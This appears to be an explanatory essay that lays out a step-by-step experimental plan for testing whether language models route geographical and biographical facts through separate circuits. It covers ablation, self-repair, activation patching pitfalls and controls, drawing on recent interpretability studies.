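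### Choosing the facts

Step 1 is to cross the type of subject with the type of answer, which a comparison of capitals with occupations can't separate:

| | The answer is a place | The answer is a person |
|---|---|---|
| **The subject is a person** | person's birthplace | person's mother |
| **The subject is a place** | country's capital | city's founder |

Components that matter for birthplaces and mothers, but not for capitals and founders, follow the type of subject. Components that matter for birthplaces and capitals follow the type of answer. It's harder to separate the type of subject from the relation, because biographical relations nearly always have a person as their subject. City founders help because founding a city is an event in a person's life, but the subject of the fact is a place. If a model can name the founders of only a few cities, the test can also include company founders,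 although a company is neither a person nor a place.

Each cell also needs a second relation, such as a landmark's country alongside a country's capital. Liu and colleagues found neurons that matter mainly for one relation, so researchers could easily mistake components that support only capitals for a geographical circuit.

Researchers should keep only facts that the model gets right in several wordings, because ablation can't reveal where a model stores a fact it hasn't learned. This filter will favour famous people and leave more facts about capitals than about people's mothers. Researchers therefore have to match the remaining geographical and biographical facts for the model's confidence, as well as for frequency and number of possible answers.

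Finally, every fact should appear in both word orders, relation first and name first, because the state at the name can reflect the question only when the relation comes first. The name-first prompts can also be used to check the software. If it works correctly, copying the state at "Marie Curie" from a question about her birthplace into one about her mother will not change the output.

### Finding candidate circuits

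Step 2 is to search for circuits using half of the subjects, keeping the other half and some of the relations for testing. A circuit found using capitals is a better candidate for a geographical circuit if it also helps the model recall which country a landmark is in than if it only helps with the capitals of countries left out of the search.

A circuit search can make unrelated prompts look like one category, because most methods score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a mixture of two tasks with little in common, addition and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means it matches the full model. But the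 circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a union of the two: 28% of its connections appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition and 55% only in the one for boxes.

If researchers label capitals, landmarks and rivers as "geography" and run a standard search, they will probably find a working geographical circuit whether or not the model has one. They should search separately for each relation and test whether each circuit works on the others. Rai and colleagues also suggest grouping prompts, without labels, by which connections matter for them before searching for circuits. The grouping itself would be a useful test of the routing claim, because the groups might match geography and biography, or they might match single relations, types of answer or just wording.

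A circuit for capitals could fail on birthplaces just because the prompts are worded differently. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In only 43 pairs did each variant's circuit work on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. The failure on birthplaces is therefore weak evidence of separate circuits unless the circuit fails more badly there than on reworded prompts about capitals.

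Researchers usually score a circuit on faithfulness, which is how closely the model's output stays the same when they replace the signals outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods on tasks in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

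The replacement signals cause much of this because they give the circuit unusual inputs. In a separate comparison of deliberately altered circuits for a task about years, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors and reversed 96 of them by restoring some of the original signals. For this experiment, replacements from other prompts are a better default than zeros, and researchers should check that their conclusions hold under a different method. They also need a third set of prompts for choosing between candidate circuits, so that the final test stays independent.

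The case for separate geographical and biographical circuits has to rest on what happens when researchers remove them. The number of components the circuits share is also worth reporting, but Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that such figures depend heavily on how researchers count. They compared circuits from two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in mathematical proofs. Overlap was high among the top ten attention heads, but fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

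### Ablating each circuit

Step 3 is to ablate each candidate circuit and measure accuracy on both categories, using new facts. Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Geographical facts | Biographical facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 90% | 88% |
| Geographical circuit ablated | 40% | 84% |
| Biographical circuit ablated | 87% | 45% |

This is a double dissociation. Ablating the geographical circuit costs 50 points on geography and 4 on biography, while ablating the biographical circuit costs 3 and 43. The size of the interaction is

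(50 − 4) + (43 − 3) = 86 percentage points

If both ablations had only damaged the model in general, scores on geography and biography would have fallen by similar amounts each time, and the interaction would be near zero. But a large interaction isn't enough. Each ablation must also lower its own category more than the other. If ablating the biographical circuit had lowered each score by only 3 points, the interaction would still be 46, but all of it would come from ablating the geographical circuit.

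Earlier studies have found both separate and overlapping sets of components. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the circuits for arithmetic and language are largely separate, even when the sentences are as structurally complex as the arithmetic expressions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) identifies sets of attention heads whose removal made models answer like people with one of several language disorders. Sets that produced different disorders shared 517 heads in total, about three times the 165 expected by chance. Two ablations can therefore have different effects even though they remove many of the same components. To show that the circuits for geographical and biographical facts are separate, researchers should also ablate the shared components alone, and then only the components unique to each circuit.

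Some of the shared components may support factual recall in general. In *Beyond Patching* (2026), restoring the contribution of two attention heads improved performance on two factual-recall tasks and had almost no effect on the other tasks. The improvements were 119 and 68 standard deviations above those from restoring random pairs of heads. If heads like these are in both candidate circuits, ablating either circuit will impair recall of both kinds of fact and hide any specialisation elsewhere in the circuits.

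Even a perfect double dissociation would show that the circuits are specialised, but not that early layers route entities to them. If both circuits ran on every prompt and the model added their outputs, removing either one could still produce the results in the table.

As in the Colosseum example, the circuit that a prompt does not need is more informative than the one it needs. On questions about capitals, researchers should ablate the biographical circuit and check whether the scores of wrong answers change. The scores should change under addition but stay almost the same under routing or lookup by matching.

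### When the model repairs the damage

Backup components can also make an important circuit look unimportant when researchers ablate it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

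Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer's logit. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost contribution. For example, if a circuit normally adds 5 to the logit of "Ottawa", ablating it might lower that logit by only 1.5, which could leave the answer unchanged.

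Self-repair could create a false dissociation or hide a real one. If the model has better backups for geographical facts than for biographical facts, ablation will make the geographical circuit look less important than it is. Researchers should therefore measure both the total effect of each ablation, with later components responding normally, and the direct effect, with later components held at their original values so they can't compensate.

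Measuring only the direct effect would be misleading, though. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. An early router would show the same pattern, because it would influence the answer only through later components.

Some compensation happens even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2 for adjacent layers, so each layer partly cancels what the previous one added. How much it cancels depends on the strength of the previous layer's output. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern.

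This affects the next step, in which researchers edit an early state. Layer 7 might partly cancel an edit made in layer 6, making the swap appear to fail for reasons unrelated to routing. Researchers should check how much of the edit remains a few layers later. Including a GPT-2 model would also help, because any result that appears only in the other families might come from this cancellation.

### Swapping the category while keeping the entity

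Step 4 tests routing itself by changing the category information in an early state, keeping the entity the same, and measuring which circuit contributes. Researchers can do this for the type of answer because the crossed design from step 1 pairs each entity with two types. For example, they can run "The birthplace of Marie Curie is" and "The mother of Marie Curie is", then copy the state at "Curie" from one prompt into the other. Since both prompts name the same entity, the two states can differ only in what the model has computed from "birthplace" or "mother".

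But that state could already contain the start of the answer, as it did when Niwa and colleagues changed the year in prompts about Cristiano Ronaldo. A cleaner edit uses the average difference in state between birthplace and mother prompts across many people, which removes most of what is specific to any one person. Researchers should calculate this difference from half of the people and test the edit on the other half. If there is a shared switch, the same edit should work for nearly everyone.

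The type of subject is harder to swap, because no prompt makes Marie Curie a country. Researchers could instead compute the average difference between the model's internal states for people and for places, then change the state at "Curie" only along that difference. The model may then have no sensible answer, since Curie has no capital, so researchers should measure how active each circuit is and how much it writes to the residual stream, as well as whether the answer changes.

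Let G be the contribution of the geographical circuit and B that of the biographical one, both relative to their normal levels. Suppose that G − B is −4 on ordinary biographical prompts and +4 on ordinary geographical ones, and that swapping the category in a biographical prompt raises it from −4 to +2. By the measure that Che and Li use, the share of the natural difference that the swap accounts for is

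(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75

A share this large would be strong evidence for a category switch if it were similar for most entities. If the shares averaged 0.75 but ranged from 0 to 1.5, the edit would probably be affecting patterns that particular neurons match.

Changing the question can also affect which components contribute much later in the model. Niwa and colleagues report that changing the relation changes which attention heads read the subject's name from the end of the prompt. They normalised the attention weights within each layer, so the result reflects which heads read the name and not just how much total attention it receives. Ablating what the relation-sensitive heads read from the name also changed the model's answer. This selection happens at the last position, after the model has processed the name, so researchers have to record the circuits that load facts at the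 name separately from the heads that extract them.

### Choosing the layer and the size of the edit

The layer where a probe detects the category most accurately may not be the best place to make the swap. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) studied how models represent the size of numbers by asking them to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the distances between states reflected numerical size most closely at layer 23. But moving the state along the direction for size at that layer affected the model's choice only 1.22 times as much as moving it in a random direction. At layer 5, where the distances reflected size less well, the ratio was 4.07.

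The evidence for this contrast is limited. The effect at layer 5 was just 2.8 percentage points, and in a Mistral model the ratios were much closer, at 2.85 for an early layer and 2.29 for a late one. Cacioli also moved the state along a single straight direction, so layer 23 might use the information in some other form. It is safest to repeat the swap at every layer. If the swap first works at layer 12 of 32, the model may select a circuit, but not in its early layers.

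The size of the edit needs as much care. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) found an early intervention that resembles a switch. They gave Gemma 2 2B questions along with a sentence that stated a false answer, which the model normally copied. When they added a vector to the layer 6 state at the false answer, the model gave the true answer from memory up to 66% of the time. The vector was the difference between the average states for irrelevant and relevant context, so it was not specific to one fact.

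However, they had to add 30 times that difference, which sharply reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Switching the model from memory to copying took only three times the difference. If a category swap worked only at 30 times its natural size, it would show that researchers can force the model to use another circuit, but not that the model normally selects circuits this way. The swap should therefore use values that occur on real prompts, as in Che and Li's tests.

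### Edits that work through an inactive pathway

Even a modest edit can produce the predicted result for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how with a tiny network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The first unit also contains the number, but no later computation uses that unit. The second unit could affect the output, but its value is always 0.

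Suppose researchers run the network on 1, which gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and try to make it behave as though the input were 5. They copy only the part of the state that lies along the direction combining h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit works even though neither h₁ nor h₂ normally carries the number to the output, because it converts a difference in h₁ between the two runs into activity in h₂.

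The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model has to work out which of two people received something. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But patching the entire MLP increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They found a stronger version of this problem in factual recall, with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Editing a fact in one layer can also activate a normally inactive pathway, which helps explain why such an edit doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

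Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute how serious this is, arguing that some reasonable explanations would count as illusions under the original definition and that the examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Researchers can test routing without settling this dispute, because two precautions take little effort. The first is to edit the residual stream instead of an MLP's neurons. In the same GPT-2 task, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, meaning the model usually came to favour the other name, and by 127.5% after the same kind of correction. Researchers can also calculate the category direction from averages instead of optimising it to produce the result they hope to see.

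The problem extends beyond single directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of patching produce states unlike any that occur naturally. It also showed with synthetic examples that such states can activate hidden pathways and seem to confirm a hypothesis. Researchers should therefore compare edited states with natural ones and give less weight to results from edited states that look unusual.

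### Blocking the path from the early state to the circuit

If the swap works, step 5 is to find out how its effect reaches the circuit. The early state might control the circuit directly, or it might change the final answer through some other route. Researchers would repeat the swap but make the circuit's components read the original state, while everything else reads the edited one. The share of the effect that the blocked path normally carries is

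path share = 1 − (effect with the path blocked / effect with the path open)

In the example above, the swap moved G − B by 6. If blocking the path reduces that change to 1.5, the path carries 1 − 1.5/6, or 75%, of the effect. Researchers should also run the opposite test, in which only the circuit receives the edited state. The two results won't always agree, because components interact. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that these interactions distort patching results more as the original and patched states get further apart, which is another reason to keep the edit small.

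It's also important to know what information the path carries. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, provide a good model for this. They trained small 10-layer transformers to find a digit of a number N in base B, where D gives the position of the digit, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For 255 in base 16, for example, the digit at position 0 is 15. The three models they trained were right 99.83% of the time on average on new combinations of N and B.

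At the token for D, a linear probe explained 96% of the variation in N / B^D. This is consistent with the model calculating the quotient at that position and sending it on to be used in finding the digit, but the probe result alone does not establish that it does so.

Darade and Thorat then tested that path. They first blocked the output positions from reading D's position in different layers. Blocking this in the first two layers reduced accuracy to 73%, while blocking it in the last six had almost no effect. Next, they replaced only what the output positions read from D's position, in every layer, with what those positions would have read on another prompt, and left the state at D's position unchanged.

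When the other prompt differed only in N, or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. If the path had carried the quotient, changing N or B should also have changed the answer. So the quotient was present at D's position, but the output used only D from there. Probes could also recover much of this information from the untrained networks, so part of the probe's success didn't depend on training.

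A test of routing could follow the same plan. Researchers would replace what the candidate circuit reads from the early state at the name, using prompts that differ in one respect at a time:

- **A different person, with the same question.** If the path carries only category information, the balance between the circuits should stay the same.
- **The same person, with a question from the other category.** If the model routes by question, the balance should shift.
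- **The same person, with another question from the same category.** The balance should stay the same, unless the model has a circuit for each relation.

If the path carries Marie Curie's identity as well as her category, lookup by matching becomes more likely. A circuit must get the entity's identity from somewhere, but the evidence for routing is strongest if a separate category signal changes how much the circuit contributes.

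Darade and Thorat could vary N, B and D independently in their arithmetic task, and they knew the right answer for every combination. The parts of a factual question are harder to vary independently. The arithmetic models were also tiny and did only one task, so equivalent results in a language model will almost certainly be less clear-cut.

### What each mechanism predicts

Late selection is the easiest mechanism to confuse with routing, and *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a hand-built transformer that shows why. The model first loads a subject's answers for every relation into separate slots. Each relation has a binary code, and each following layer checks one digit of that code and clears the slots that don't match. With eight relations, three layers reduce eight answers to one. In each of these layers, the digit determines which of two attention heads is active,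 so different questions use different heads even though the model loaded the same facts beforehand.

The table lists what each mechanism predicts at the three steps that intervene on the model. These predictions apply only if the model has specialised circuits, because otherwise the experiment ends at step 3.

| | Step 3: ablate a circuit | Step 4: swap the early category | Step 5: block the path to the circuit |
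|---|---|---|---|
| **Routing** | Impairs its own category; the off-topic circuit contributes almost nothing | A different circuit contributes, with a similar shift for most entities | Most of the shift disappears; the path carries category information |
| **Addition** | Impairs its own category; removing the off-topic circuit also changes the scores of wrong answers | Both circuits keep contributing; only general support for a type of answer changes | Little effect, because there was little shift to block |
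| **Lookup by matching** | Impairs the facts whose patterns its neurons match | The effect varies from entity to entity | Removes the entity's identity along with the category |
| **Late selection** | Removing what loads the facts impairs many questions about an entity; removing late heads impairs particular questions | The same facts are loaded at the name | Little effect at the name; blocking the question's path to the last position matters more |

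Only the combination of results in the first row would support routing. Results from real models may well fall between the rows. For instance, a category share of 0.3 might mean that the early state adjusts how much each circuit contributes without switching either one off. Researchers should decide what share would count as routing before they run the experiment, or they could read almost any result as partial support.

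### Controls

Step 6 is to rule out general damage to the model and coincidence as explanations for the results. For every circuit, researchers should also ablate many random sets of components that match the circuit in layer and contribution to the output, as Niwa and colleagues did for attention heads.

Each category swap needs to be compared with random edits of the same size and with meaningful but irrelevant edits, such as a change from present to past tense. If changing the tense shifts the balance between the circuits as much as changing the category does, the circuits are just sensitive to changes in the prompt. Testing the model on an unrelated task, such as simple addition, would show whether an intervention has damaged it more generally.

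Researchers should run the experiment on several models of different families and sizes, especially since Llama-2-13B has a group of neurons for facts about location that Llama-2-7B lacks. Where possible, they should also compare models that differ only in the random numbers used to initialise them. Darade and Thorat compared three such transformers and found that 17 of the 18 connections between positions in their circuits appeared in all three. If geographical and biographical circuits appeared in one copy of a language model but not in another, they would be an accident of training and not a general feature of how transformers recall facts.

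Finally, the experiment should include models whose mechanism researchers already know. The small mixture-of-experts models that Nandakumar and colleagues trained to send each relation to an assigned expert would be a good positive control, because the test should find routing there. The hand-built transformer that loads every answer before selecting one would be a good negative control. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* suggests a further check, since it added to models pathways that have no effect on ordinary prompts, to test whether various methods detect interventions that work through them. If the routing test passes all three checks, a negative result in an ordinary language model would also be much more informative.
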